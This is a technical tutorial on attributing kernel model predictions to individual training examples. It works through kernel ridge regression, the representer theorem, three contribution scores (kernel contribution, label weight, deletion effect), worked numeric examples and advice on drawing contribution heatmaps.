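# Explaining a model's predictions by kernel weights over its training examples

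## What a kernel model is and why its predictions trace back to training examples

A kernel model is a machine-learning model that makes each prediction by comparing a new input with the examples it learned from. It scores the input's similarity to each example, multiplies each score by a fixed number, and adds up the results. Someone who receives a prediction, such as a house's sale price, may want to know which examples it is based on. For most kinds of model, that question has no exact answer. A kernel model offers an exact starting point because its prediction is a sum with one term for each example.

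A training example pairs an input x_i with a label y_i, the correct answer for that input. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, use the case of a particle detector, where the input is a list of energy readings from the sensors and the label is 0 if an electron caused the readings and 1 if a proton did. In other problems the label is a quantity, such as a price. The number of training examples is n.

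### From features to kernels

Kernel models build on ordinary linear regression. Linear regression rarely works on raw inputs, so a modeller usually begins by using a function φ, called the feature map, to turn each input x into a list of M numbers, called its features. For instance, to fit a curve when x is a single number, one might use φ(x) = (1, x, x²). The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = w · φ(x), and fitting the model means finding good weights w.

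A kernel is a function k(x, x') that measures how similar two inputs are. It equals the inner product of their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x'), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A kernel can often be computed without computing the features. For example, if each input is a pair of numbers, computing (x · x')² gives the inner product for the features φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²).

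The Gaussian kernel is the most familiar example:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is a length scale that the modeller chooses. Identical inputs score 1, inputs one length scale apart score 0.61, and inputs three length scales apart score 0.01. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, expands the exponential as a power series to show that there are infinitely many features behind this kernel. The choice of ℓ determines which training examples count as close to a given input, so two modellers with the same data and different length scales can trace the same prediction to different examples.

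A similarity score k must meet two conditions to be a kernel. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, state them in terms of the Gram matrix K, the n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is k(x_i, x_j). The score must be symmetric, and for any inputs x_1, …, x_n and any numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs must be at least zero. Every score that meets both conditions is an inner product in some feature space, even if no one knows what the features are.

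### Kernel ridge regression

Suppose the modeller now fits the weights by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. The best w minimises

Σ (y_i − w · φ(x_i))² + λ‖w‖²

where λ is a positive number that sets how heavily size counts against a fit. The penalty is there for a reason. With a rich enough feature space, infinitely many functions fit the training labels equally well, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out, and the penalty picks out a single one. It also keeps the fit from chasing noise.

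Stack the features of the training examples as the rows of a matrix Φ, and the labels into a list y. Calculus gives the best weights:

w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀ y

This formula contains ΦᵀΦ, an M × M table that compares features with each other. An identity, which Ting proves by multiplying out both sides, swaps it for a table that compares examples:

(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀ = Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix ΦΦᵀ on the right holds the inner products between training examples, so it is the Gram matrix K. Put this into f(x) = w · φ(x), and the features appear only inside inner products, each of which is a kernel value. What remains is

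f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

This is kernel ridge regression. The α_i are its coefficients, one fixed number per training example. They depend on the training data, the kernel and λ, but not on the new input x. Computing them naively takes on the order of n³ steps (Gong, Choi and Dwivedi, 2024, *Supervised Kernel Thinning*), and each prediction afterwards takes n kernel evaluations. Tracing a prediction to its examples adds almost no computation, because making the prediction already requires computing every term.

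The coefficients are easy to misread. Multiplying the formula for α through by K + λI and rearranging gives

α_i = (y_i − f(x_i)) / λ

So each coefficient is the fitted model's error on the corresponding training example, divided by the penalty. If the model fits an example perfectly, that example's coefficient is zero. The coefficient does not measure how typical or informative the example is.

A model with two training examples illustrates this. Let the inputs be 0 and 1, with labels 1 and 0, a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, and λ = 0.1. The coefficients are about 1.31 and −0.72. The second example lowers predictions even though its label is zero, because a model fitted to the first example alone would predict about 0.55 at the second input. When both are fitted, the second example's negative coefficient cancels most of the first example's contribution there.

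### The representer theorem

The prediction is also a sum over training examples for losses other than the squared error used in the derivation above. The statisticians George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved a first version of this general result in 1971, and *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended it to the form now in use.

In Hofmann and colleagues' version, a modeller searches all the functions a kernel can produce for one that minimises a loss plus a penalty. The loss can be any that depends on the function only through its values at the training inputs. The penalty must strictly increase with the function's norm, which in feature terms is the length of w. Every minimiser then has the form Σ α_i k(x, x_i), with one term per training example.

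The proof splits the weights w into a weighted sum of the training examples' features and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder has an inner product of zero with every φ(x_i), so it changes neither the predictions on the training set nor the loss. But any nonzero remainder makes w longer, which raises the penalty, so the best w has no remainder. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument directly to functions, which covers kernels with infinitely many features.

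Hofmann and colleagues note that if the penalty can stay flat while the norm grows, some minimisers may not be weighted sums of kernels over the training examples, although an equally good one always is. The representer theorem doesn't cover other kinds of penalty, such as the sum of the absolute values of the feature weights (the lasso). It also doesn't cover the usual training of a neural network, because the network's features change as it learns. Accounts of networks as kernel models therefore need a separate argument.

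The theorem guarantees that suitable coefficients exist but not that they are unique, which matters for anyone who wants to credit particular examples. Kanagawa and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression has a unique best function, but that the usual formula for the coefficients α gives only one of possibly many solutions. If the same input occurs twice in the training data, its two terms share one kernel value, so only the sum of their coefficients affects any prediction. One could assign the whole sum to either copy without changing the model. The standard formula splits it evenly when the labels agree, which is a sensible convention, though the predictions alone don't require it.

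### The same formula from probability

Many practitioners derive the formula from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. They start with this distribution, assume that each label equals the true function value plus random noise of variance σ², and update on the training data. If the starting mean is zero, the updated mean at a new input x is Σ α_i k(x, x_i), with α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y. This is kernel ridge regression with σ² in place of λ, so predictions trace back to training examples in the same way.

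(Conventions differ on the penalty. Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared error over the training set instead of summing it, which puts nλ where the formulas here have λ. Anyone who recomputes the coefficients of somebody else's model should check which version it uses.)

The Gaussian process also gives a variance for each prediction, which a user should probably check before asking which training examples contributed. With a Gaussian kernel, the variance is small near dense training data and returns to its prior value far from the data. Far from the data, all the kernel values are also close to zero, and the mean returns to zero. The training examples can still be ranked by the size of their terms, but the top of the ranking means very little there.

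### Averages, signed weights and support vectors

The plainest way to predict from similar cases is to average their labels. Nadaraya and Watson each proposed this in 1964, and the method carries both names. Its prediction is

f(x) = Σ k(x, x_i) y_i / Σ k(x, x_i)

If the kernel is never negative, the weights on the labels are never negative either, and they always sum to one, so a statement such as "this example supplied 40% of the prediction" can be taken literally. If the kernel equals 1 within some radius and 0 beyond it, the method becomes a plain average over nearby examples, as *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) observes. The method is simple and requires no fitting, but it doesn't account for redundancy, so ten copies of one training example count ten times.

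Kernel ridge regression also produces a weighted sum of the labels, because α is itself a linear function of y. But Gong and colleagues point out that its weights can be negative, even when every kernel value is positive, and need not sum to one. Take the two-example model again and ask for a prediction at −1, to the left of both inputs. Nadaraya-Watson averaging gives the two labels weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Kernel ridge regression gives them 0.69 and −0.26, which sum to 0.43. The negative weight does not mean that the second example is unlike the new input, only further away than the first. It arises because the matrix inverse adjusts for the similarity between the two training examples themselves. By the same mechanism, near-duplicates share their influence instead of multiplying it, which is an advantage for prediction. For explanation it is awkward, since percentages no longer work,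 and since dividing the prediction by coefficients gives a different split from dividing it by labels. (The second example's label is zero, so its label adds nothing at −1, whereas its coefficient term there is −0.10.)

Support vector machines, a family of models used mostly to sort inputs into two classes, also predict with a sum over training examples, but most of the coefficients are zero. The usual loss is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, a band around the boundary, so that example gets a coefficient of zero. The examples with nonzero coefficients are called support vectors. When a boundary can separate the two classes completely, the support vectors are the training points nearest to it, and Duarte and colleagues stress that these points alone determine where the boundary lies. In messier data, they include points inside the margin or on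 the wrong side of the boundary. An explanation drawn from a support vector machine is therefore short, which users tend to like, but it consists of borderline and misclassified cases, which will seem odd to a reader who expects typical members of the class.

### Examples and features as two ways to add up one number

Most explanations of model predictions point to input features: the bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was low. An explanation by examples points to other cases, such as earlier applicants who resembled this one and defaulted. For a kernel model with a finite list of features, the two are different ways of adding up the same table. Since w = Σ α_i φ(x_i), the prediction is the sum, over every example i and every feature m, of

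α_i φ_m(x_i) φ_m(x)

The prediction f(x) is a sum over both training examples and features. Adding over the examples first leaves one term per feature, w_m φ_m(x), while adding over the features first leaves one term per example, α_i k(x, x_i).

Writing a prediction as a sum over features hides how much each training example contributed, while a sum over examples hides the contribution of each feature. Ting notes that in regression on explicit features every feature has a weight that measures its importance, while a kernel may give a less direct view of which aspects of the input matter. For example, a large term for one past applicant shows that the model treated that applicant as similar to the new one, but not whether the similarity lay in income, age or postcode. With a Gaussian kernel, the list of features is infinite, so only the sum over examples can be written out in full. A user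 who needs to know why two cases count as similar has to examine the kernel itself.

### Several classes: logits and softmax

When there are more than two classes, a model usually computes one score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, so that class c with logit z_c gets

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j)

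with the sum running over all the classes. A kernel model for several classes has a separate coefficient for each pair of training example and class, and each logit is its own sum over the training examples.

Only the logits split into these sums, because converting them to probabilities by exponentiating and dividing mixes the terms together. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a training example can contribute heavily to the winning class's logit and still have no effect on the outcome if it contributes equally to all the others. The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities and also splits into one term per training example.

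## Computing how much each training example contributes

"The weight of example i" in a prediction can mean any of three quantities. In the small model below, one of them is 35 times as large as another for the same example. All three are exact, so a list of "the most important training examples" means little unless its author says which quantity was used to rank them.

### Three meanings of an example's weight

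Write k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each of the n training examples, and

C = (K + λI)⁻¹

for the inverse matrix in kernel ridge regression. The prediction is the product f(x) = k(x)ᵀ C y. Multiplying C by the labels first gives the coefficients α = C y. Multiplying C by the kernel values first gives a different list of n numbers, the label weights w(x) = C k(x). So the same prediction has two exact expansions:

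f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i) = Σ w_i(x) y_i

The kernel contribution of example i to the fitted function's prediction is its term in the first sum, α_i k(x, x_i). Removing that term while leaving every other coefficient unchanged would lower the prediction by exactly this amount.

The label contribution is w_i(x) y_i, the term in the second sum. The label weights depend on the inputs, the kernel and λ, but not on any label. Changing the label of example i by δ and refitting the model therefore moves the prediction at x by exactly w_i(x) δ, however large δ is. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, checked this on a synthetic regression problem with 2,000 training examples. They changed one label at a time, refitted the model, and compared the actual shifts in prediction with w_i(x) δ. The two matched perfectly at every penalty they tried,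 from 0.1 down to a millionth.

Label weights suit questions about what the training data recorded. In a well-known set of Californian house values, for instance, every value above $500,000 appears as $500,001. An analyst who wonders how predictions would change if those values had been recorded 20% higher can multiply each label change by its label weight and add up the results. (Geertsema and Geertsema asked this question of a neural network, for which the answer is only approximate.)

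Economists use label weights to explain single forecasts. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (2024) treats a forecast as a weighted combination of past values of the variable, which an analyst can plot as a time series. According to its abstract, this "leads nowhere" for some data, such as large cross-sections, but is recommended where there are many predictors and few observations. In *LGB+* (2026), a forecast of an interest-rate spread for late 2024 put the most weight on quarters from earlier episodes when monetary policy had sharply reversed. An economist can use what they know of those episodes to judge whether the weights make sense, which would be much harder if the weights were on ten thousand anonymous loan applicants.

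The deletion effect is the original prediction minus the prediction after someone removes example i and refits the model. It equals

α_i w_i(x) / C_ii

where C_ii is the i-th entry on the diagonal of C.

### Deriving the deletion effect

Refitting without example i means inverting a smaller matrix, K + λI with row i and column i removed. The inverse of that smaller matrix is already contained in C. Put example i last and cut both matrices into blocks:

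K + λI = [ A  a ; aᵀ  d ]  and  C = [ P  q ; qᵀ  c ]

Here A is the smaller matrix, and c is C_ii. The product of the two matrices is the identity, which gives two equations for the upper blocks:

A P + a qᵀ = I  and  A q + c a = 0

The second equation gives a = −A q / c. Substituting this into the first gives A (P − q qᵀ / c) = I, so the inverse of A is P − q qᵀ / c.

To apply this without cutting up any lists, write C_i for the i-th column of C and take the full-size matrix C − C_i C_iᵀ / C_ii. Its i-th row and column are all zeros, and the rest is the inverse of A. The prediction without example i is therefore

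f₋ᵢ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (C − C_i C_iᵀ / C_ii) y

Since k(x)ᵀ C_i is w_i(x) and C_iᵀ y is α_i, the difference f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) is α_i w_i(x) / C_ii. Zhang and Zhang (2021) use the same update in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, taking it from work on Gaussian processes that learn from one example at a time.

The ratio α_i / C_ii has a meaning of its own. Setting x = x_i in the formula and simplifying gives

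α_i / C_ii = y_i − f₋ᵢ(x_i)

The deletion effect of example i is its label weight times its leave-one-out error, which is the error the model makes on example i when trained on all the others. Deleting the example changes a prediction exactly as much as replacing its label with the value that a model trained on the other examples predicts for it. If that model predicts the label perfectly, deleting the example changes no prediction, even if its label weight is large.

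The derivation holds λ fixed, but some software uses nλ in its place, so removing one example also lowers the effective penalty. A modeller who chooses λ again after each deletion changes it by some other amount. In a large training set, the drop from nλ to (n − 1)λ adds nearly the same amount to every example's deletion effect at a given x. The differences between examples therefore barely change, though the signs of individual effects can.

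### A worked example

Take two training examples that are near-duplicates, with a kernel value of 0.9 between them and 1 between each example and itself. Example 1 has label 1 and example 2 has label 0. The penalty λ is 0.1, and the new input x has kernel values of 0.95 with example 1 and 0.8 with example 2. Then

K + λI = [ 1.1  0.9 ; 0.9  1.1 ]  and  C = [ 2.75  −2.25 ; −2.25  2.75 ]

The coefficients are α = (2.75, −2.25), and the prediction is 2.75 × 0.95 − 2.25 × 0.8 = 0.8125. The label weights are w(x) = (0.8125, 0.0625).

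| | Kernel contribution | Label contribution | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2.6125 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| Example 2 | −1.8 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Sum | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.761 |

Example 2 scores −1.8, 0 or −0.051, depending on the question.

The kernel contribution of −1.8 is a cancellation like the one in the earlier two-example model, but larger because the inputs are nearly identical and their labels differ. Most of it offsets an excess that exists only because the model fitted the two examples together. Without example 2, the coefficient of example 1 would be 0.91 instead of 2.75.

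Example 2's label contribution is 0 because its label is 0. It would be 0 at any input and with any label weight, so it doesn't show that example 2 is irrelevant. The label weight of 0.0625 is more informative here. If example 2 had been labelled 1, the prediction would have been 0.875.

Fitting the model to example 1 alone checks the deletion effect. The prediction is then 0.95 / 1.1 = 0.864, so including example 2 lowers it by 0.051. The leave-one-out calculation gives the same answer. The model fitted to example 1 alone predicts 0.818 for example 2, whose label is 0, so the error is −0.818. Multiplying that error by the label weight of 0.0625 gives −0.051.

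Someone who wants to know whether the model would have predicted differently without their record needs the deletion effect. An auditor who suspects a label is wrong needs the label weight. The kernel contribution is right for checking the fitted model's arithmetic. But a reader who sees a contribution of −1.8 beside a prediction of 0.81 will probably think example 2 is a powerful counterexample, even though removing it barely changes the prediction.

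### Can axioms choose between them?

One way to settle on a score is to write down properties that any reasonable score should have and find out which scores have them. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, did this for scores that a training example receives for its effect on the prediction at another input. Five of their axioms determine the form of the score:

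- Continuity: a tiny change in the new input causes only a tiny change in the score.
- Self-explanation: a training example that scores zero for the prediction at its own input scores zero everywhere.
- Symmetric zero: if example i scores zero at example j, then j scores zero at i, provided that both have nonzero scores at themselves.
- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the scores around any closed loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions. For three examples, the scores of 1 at 2, 2 at 3 and 3 at 1 have the same product as the scores of 1 at 3, 3 at 2 and 2 at 1.
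- Irreducibility: for any set of training examples, the table of their scores at one another has a determinant of at least zero.

They prove that a score satisfies these axioms if and only if it equals the training example's importance times a kernel between that example and the new input. The importance is a number that does not depend on the new input.

The proof relies mainly on the cycle axiom. If a score has this form, dividing the score of i at j by the score of j at i cancels the kernel value and leaves the ratio of their importances. So one can give a reference example importance 1 and find the importance of any other example by multiplying these ratios along a chain of examples that leads to the reference. The cycle axiom guarantees that every chain gives the same importance. Dividing the scores by the importances then leaves a symmetric function, and the continuity and irreducibility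 axioms make it a kernel.

The irreducibility axiom is too strong as written. For a single training example, it requires the example's score at its own input to be at least zero. Example 2's kernel contribution at its own input is −2.25, which violates the axiom, even though the theorem allows negative importances. The simplest fix is to apply the determinant condition to the kernel and leave the importances unconstrained.

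With that repair, all three meanings pass. The kernel contribution has the required form already, with importance α_i and kernel k. For the other two, suppose that K is invertible and define a new function of two inputs:

h(x, z) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ C k(z)

The function h is a kernel because K⁻¹C is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. This follows because K⁻¹ and C each have these properties, and they commute since C is built from K. If x is the training input x_i, then k(x_i) is the i-th column of K, and multiplying it by K⁻¹ gives a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. So h(x_i, z) is the i-th entry of C k(z), which is the label weight w_i(z). Each label weight is therefore a value of the kernel h, which differs from the kernel the modeller chose.

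| | Importance of the example | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel contribution | α_i, the training error divided by λ | k |
| Label contribution | y_i, the label | h |
| Deletion effect | α_i / C_ii, the leave-one-out error | h |

Another of Tsai and colleagues' axioms, efficiency, requires the scores of all the training examples to sum to the prediction. It rules out the deletion effect, whose scores sum to 0.761 in the worked example, where the prediction is 0.8125. Kernel contributions and label contributions both sum to the prediction exactly. The axioms therefore allow either −1.8 or 0 as the score of example 2, and uniqueness is not a valid reason to prefer a ranking by kernel contributions. The theorem does exclude scores of a different form, such as those in which an example's importance changes with the input being explained.

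### The equivalent kernel

The label weights are harder to picture than the kernel that produces them. As *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression* explains, they involve a matrix inverse and depend on exactly where the training inputs lie. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe their typical shape with an idealisation that Silverman introduced in 1984, which treats the training inputs as spread evenly over the input space at some density. The inputs' individual positions then no longer matter, and the label weights follow a smooth curve around the new input, called the equivalent kernel.

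Rasmussen and Williams plot this curve for 50 training inputs scattered over an interval of length 1, with a Gaussian kernel whose length scale is 0.063. Although the Gaussian kernel is positive everywhere, the equivalent kernel with a noise variance of 0.1 oscillates away from its central peak, dipping below zero on either side. With a noise variance of 10, the dips shrink, and the curve is about as wide as the Gaussian kernel but lower, because the model averages over a wider range of inputs. The curve narrows as training examples are added, even though the length scale stays the same.

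A negative label weight at a moderate distance from the new input is normal and doesn't indicate a fault in the data. The length scale alone doesn't determine how far an example's label influences predictions. In a dense region, nearby examples get nearly all the weight, and an example one length scale away may get almost none, even though its kernel value is 0.61.

### How the penalty changes the scores

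Modellers normally choose λ to make predictions accurate, but the choice can also reverse an explanation. The next table gives the scores of example 2 in the worked example for four values of the penalty λ. It shows the label weight instead of the label contribution, because the contribution is zero throughout.

| λ | Prediction | Kernel contribution | Label weight | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
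| 0.01 | 1.140 | −3.427 | −0.224 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.813 | −1.800 | 0.063 | −0.051 |
| 1 | 0.370 | −0.226 | 0.233 | −0.105 |
| 10 | 0.081 | −0.006 | 0.066 | −0.005 |

With λ = 0.01, example 2 raises the prediction even though its label is 0. The model now fits both labels closely, so the function climbs steeply from example 2 to example 1. It keeps climbing to a value above 1 at the new input, which lies on the far side of example 1 from example 2. Without example 2, the function would not have this slope. The label weight and the deletion effect of example 2 both change sign at a λ of about 0.07, but the kernel contribution is negative in every row and does not reflect this change.

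As λ grows, C approaches the identity matrix divided by λ, and all three scores approach y_i k(x, x_i) / λ, but the prediction also shrinks toward zero. The scores also agree at any λ if every pair of different training examples has a kernel value of zero, because K and C are then diagonal. The scores therefore differ only when some training examples are similar to one another.

As λ falls towards zero with K invertible, the training errors vanish, but all three scores settle at finite values. (Influence functions, a common approximation to deletion, multiply the label weight by the training error, so they vanish too.)

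The penalty and the length scale also trade off against each other. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fitted the noise level with the length scale fixed at other values. The best noise level was 0.00005 for a length scale of 0.3 and 0.89 for a length scale of 3. Their data include two neighbouring points with different labels. The model with the correct length scale treats the difference as noise, whereas the short-scale model has to bend sharply to fit both points, which takes large coefficients of opposite sign, as in the worked example. Recomputing the scores for a few values of λ and the length scale that predict about equally well can reveal examples whose scores change sign and are therefore less trustworthy.

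### Near-duplicates

Real training sets contain duplicates and near-duplicates, such as repeated photographs, resubmitted forms and several sales of the same house. Suppose a training set consists of ten identical copies of one example with label 1, and the new input is also identical to them. With λ = 0.1, the prediction is 10 / 10.1 = 0.990. Each copy's kernel contribution and label contribution are both 0.099, a tenth of the total. But each copy's deletion effect is only 0.001, because the other nine give almost the same prediction without it. A ranking by deletion effects would therefore put every copy near the bottom, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

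The remedy is to delete the group together. The block inversion above works in the same way for a set S of examples, and the effect of removing all of them is

w_S(x)ᵀ (C_SS)⁻¹ α_S

where the subscripts pick out the entries that belong to the set. For the ten copies this gives 0.990, the whole prediction.

Duplicates whose labels disagree distort the kernel contributions instead. If the two examples in the worked calculation were exact copies, with a kernel value of 1 between them and labels of 1 and 0, their coefficients would be about 5.24 and −4.76. These sum to 0.48, but the gap between them grows without limit as λ shrinks. The split between exact copies is a matter of convention, and Tsai and colleagues justify the usual formula on the grounds that it ties each coefficient to how sensitive the loss is to the prediction for that example. Label contributions and deletion effects need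 no such convention, because they depend only on how the fitted function, which is unique, responds to a change in the data.

Summing the scores in a cluster of near-duplicates and reporting the cluster as one item removes most of these problems. If the cluster's kernel values with the rest of the training set are near zero, its total kernel contribution, its total label contribution and the effect of deleting the whole cluster are nearly equal. In the worked example, all three are 0.8125 for the pair.

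### A constant offset

The formulas so far pull every prediction towards zero where there is little data, which makes no sense for house prices. Most practical models therefore add a constant b to the prediction and leave it out of the penalty. The best constant and coefficients are

b = (1ᵀ C y) / (1ᵀ C 1) and α = C (y − b1)

where 1 stands for a list of n ones. In the worked example, b is 0.5, the coefficients become 2.5 and −2.5, and the prediction rises to 0.875. The kernel contributions are 2.375 and −2, which sum to 0.375. The remaining 0.5 is the constant, and it belongs to no single example. An explanation by kernel contributions has to list it on a line of its own.

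The constant b is a weighted sum of the labels, so it can be included in the label weights, which become 0.875 and 0.125. These sum to one, as they must in any model of this kind, because raising every label by the same amount raises the constant by that amount, without changing the penalty, and so raises every prediction equally. Individual weights can still be negative.

Weights that sum to one also fix a weakness of label contributions, which is that they depend on where the label scale has its zero. Example 2 scored 0 only because its class happened to be coded as 0. With weights that sum to one, an analyst can choose any reference value r and write

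f(x) − r = Σ w_i(x) (y_i − r)

With the average label, 0.5, as the reference, example 1 contributes 0.4375 and example 2 contributes −0.0625. These add up to 0.375, the difference between the prediction and the average. For labels such as prices or temperatures, contributions relative to the average are usually more sensible to report, as long as the reference value appears next to the scores.

### Several classes

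With several classes, kernel ridge regression can fit one score per class, with each training example labelled 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. All the classes share the same C, so example i has one label weight w_i(x) but a separate coefficient for each class. Its label contributes only to its own class's score, but its kernel contributions and deletion effects are spread over the scores of all the classes.

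The worked example can be treated as a two-class problem, without the constant. Example 1 belongs to class A and example 2 to class B. Example 2's scores for class A are −1.8, 0 and −0.051, as before, and its scores for class B are 2.2, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Subtracting the class B scores from the class A scores gives −4.0, −0.0625 and −0.114. The second score is no longer zero, so example 2 now counts against class A under all three meanings, though still by very different amounts.

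Classifiers more often use the softmax function and the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared length of the weights, the coefficient of example i for class c is

α_ic = (y_ic − p_c(x_i)) / λ

which is again an error divided by the penalty. But the coefficients now depend on the labels in a nonlinear way, so the exact formulas for label weights and deletion effects no longer hold, and one has to approximate them or refit. Geertsema and Geertsema compute the approximate response to a small change in the labels, with a separate number for each class that a label might move to. Relabelling a handwritten 3 as a 5 and relabelling it as an 8 are different changes, and a single score per training example cannot distinguish them.

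### What the calculation costs

An exact solution takes on the order of n³ steps and has to store n² kernel values. For a million training examples, the Gram matrix takes up 8 terabytes at double precision. In practice, one makes predictions by factorising K + λI into triangular matrices, as Rasmussen and Williams do, rather than by computing its inverse. The factorisation takes about n³/6 steps, and solving each triangular system afterwards takes about n²/2.

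Computing a prediction already produces the kernel contributions, but label weights require solving two triangular systems for each new input, which takes about n² steps. Deletion effects also require the diagonal of C, which takes another calculation of order n³, done only once. After that, each example's deletion effect on a prediction takes one multiplication and one division, whereas refitting the model n times would take on the order of n⁴ steps. If the refitted model itself is needed, for instance to delete a second example, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) gives a way to update the whole inverse in on the order of n² steps for a model with one output.

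When the kernel comes from an explicit list of M features and M is smaller than n, the identity from linear regression avoids the large matrix:

w_i(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x_i)

This needs only an M × M inverse, and the main cost, of order nM², grows in proportion to the number of examples.

For other kernels, large training sets require an approximation, which can change which examples have kernel contributions. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples from a robot arm and used a method called subset of regressors, which keeps kernel terms for only 4,096 of them. The labels of all 44,484 still help determine the coefficients of those terms. More than 40,000 examples therefore have label contributions but no kernel contributions, so a ranking by kernel contributions would omit nine tenths of the data that shaped the prediction.

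## Drawing and reading a heatmap of contributions

A model with a thousand training examples produces a thousand contributions for every prediction, too many to read as a list. A heatmap shows them as a grid of coloured cells, with a row for each new input and a column for each training example. A reader can compare many predictions at once and notice, for instance, that one training example affects all of them.

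### Drawing the grid

The analyst first chooses which output to explain. For a model that predicts a price, this is the prediction itself. For a classifier, it is normally the difference between two classes' logits. Every row should use the same pair of classes. If each row compared its own top two classes, a positive cell would mean different things in different rows.

The analyst next computes one signed score per training example for each new input. Any of the three scores (kernel contribution, label contribution, deletion effect) will do, provided it is named in the caption. Kernel contributions take the least computation. To get them, the analyst takes the table of kernel values, which has a row for each new input and a column for each training example, and multiplies each column by that example's coefficient. Any constant offset goes in its own column. Each row should then add up to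 the prediction for that input, and checking this is a quick way to catch coding errors.

The columns usually look like random speckle when left in file order. Sorting both rows and columns by class, and by cluster within each class, puts similar examples side by side. Sorting columns by the size of their contributions works only for a single row, because the order differs from row to row.

The colour scale needs a neutral colour at zero and the same range on both sides. Plotting software often stretches the scale from the smallest value to the largest. If the contributions run from −0.65 to 1.75, the neutral colour lands at 0.55, and an example that contributes nothing looks negative. All rows should share one scale. With a separate scale for each row, the row for an input far from all the training data looks as vivid as any other, although its contributions are all close to zero. If a few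 extreme cells make the rest look pale, the analyst can cap the scale at the 99th percentile of the absolute values and say so in the caption.

A heatmap of a large training set has more columns than a screen has pixels, and software that averages neighbouring columns will cancel positive cells against negative ones. *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning* (2023), which fits Gaussian processes to molecular data, suggests that a precise contribution for each point in a large dataset may be more than users need. It proposes clustering the training data with the model's own kernel instead. A heatmap can then show each cluster's positive and negative totals in separate columns so that they don't cancel.

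### A small heatmap in numbers

Take five training examples on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11. The first two have label 1 and the other three have label −1. The model is kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, a length scale of 1 and λ = 0.1. These are the kernel contributions for four new inputs:

| New input | 0 (label 1) | 1 (label 1) | 2 (label −1) | 10 (label −1) | 11 (label −1) | Prediction |
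|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.75 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.75 | −1.77 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |
| 2.5 | 0.003 | 0.64 | −1.77 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |
| 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.52 | −1.03 |

The training example at 0 is almost invisible, although it is an ordinary member of its class. The model fits it almost perfectly, so its coefficient is only 0.06.

### Why a map of kernel values is a different picture

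Some analysts plot only the kernel values, without the coefficients. In the first row of the example, the kernel values for the training inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.32. The first two examples are equally similar to the new input, yet the kernel contribution of one is 31 times that of the other. All three values are positive, so the heatmap doesn't show that the contributions of the examples at 1 and 2 have opposite signs.

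Kernel values don't depend on the labels. *Towards the design of chemical reactions* (2020) uses kernel ridge regression to predict the energy barriers of two competing reactions from the starting molecules. When the models for the two reactions use the same description of the molecules, they have the same kernel matrix and differ only in their coefficients, which come from the labels. A heatmap of kernel values would therefore be identical for the two reactions, even where the predictions disagree.

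Such a map can still show whether the training set contains anything like the new input. *Combined Modeling Approaches for Assessing Sodium-Iodide Symporter Inhibition*, a toxicology study, lists the five nearest training compounds for each compound it predicts. It measures similarity by how much two molecules' structural features overlap, and the nearest training compound scores 0.47 on average. Some of the predicted compounds lie among training compounds with the opposite label. A toxicologist would want to know that, but the list does not show how much each neighbour contributed to the prediction.

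### Reading the patterns

Every cell is a coefficient multiplied by a kernel value, so a bright cell can come from a large coefficient, a close match or both. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) splits scores for neural networks in a similar way, into terms for the loss and a term for similarity. Plotting the coefficients as a strip above the heatmap and the kernel values as a second heatmap below it usually shows which factor is responsible.

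A **band** is a run of neighbouring columns that have the same colour in many rows. When the columns are in class order, the usual cause is class structure. With labels of 1 and −1, the penalty pulls fitted values towards zero, so most examples labelled 1 have positive coefficients and most examples labelled −1 have negative ones. If the band also appears in the map of kernel values, its examples are similar to the new inputs in those rows. If it doesn't, the band reflects only the signs and sizes of the coefficients. Subtracting each column's average over all the rows removes what the predictions have in common. Each row then sums to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

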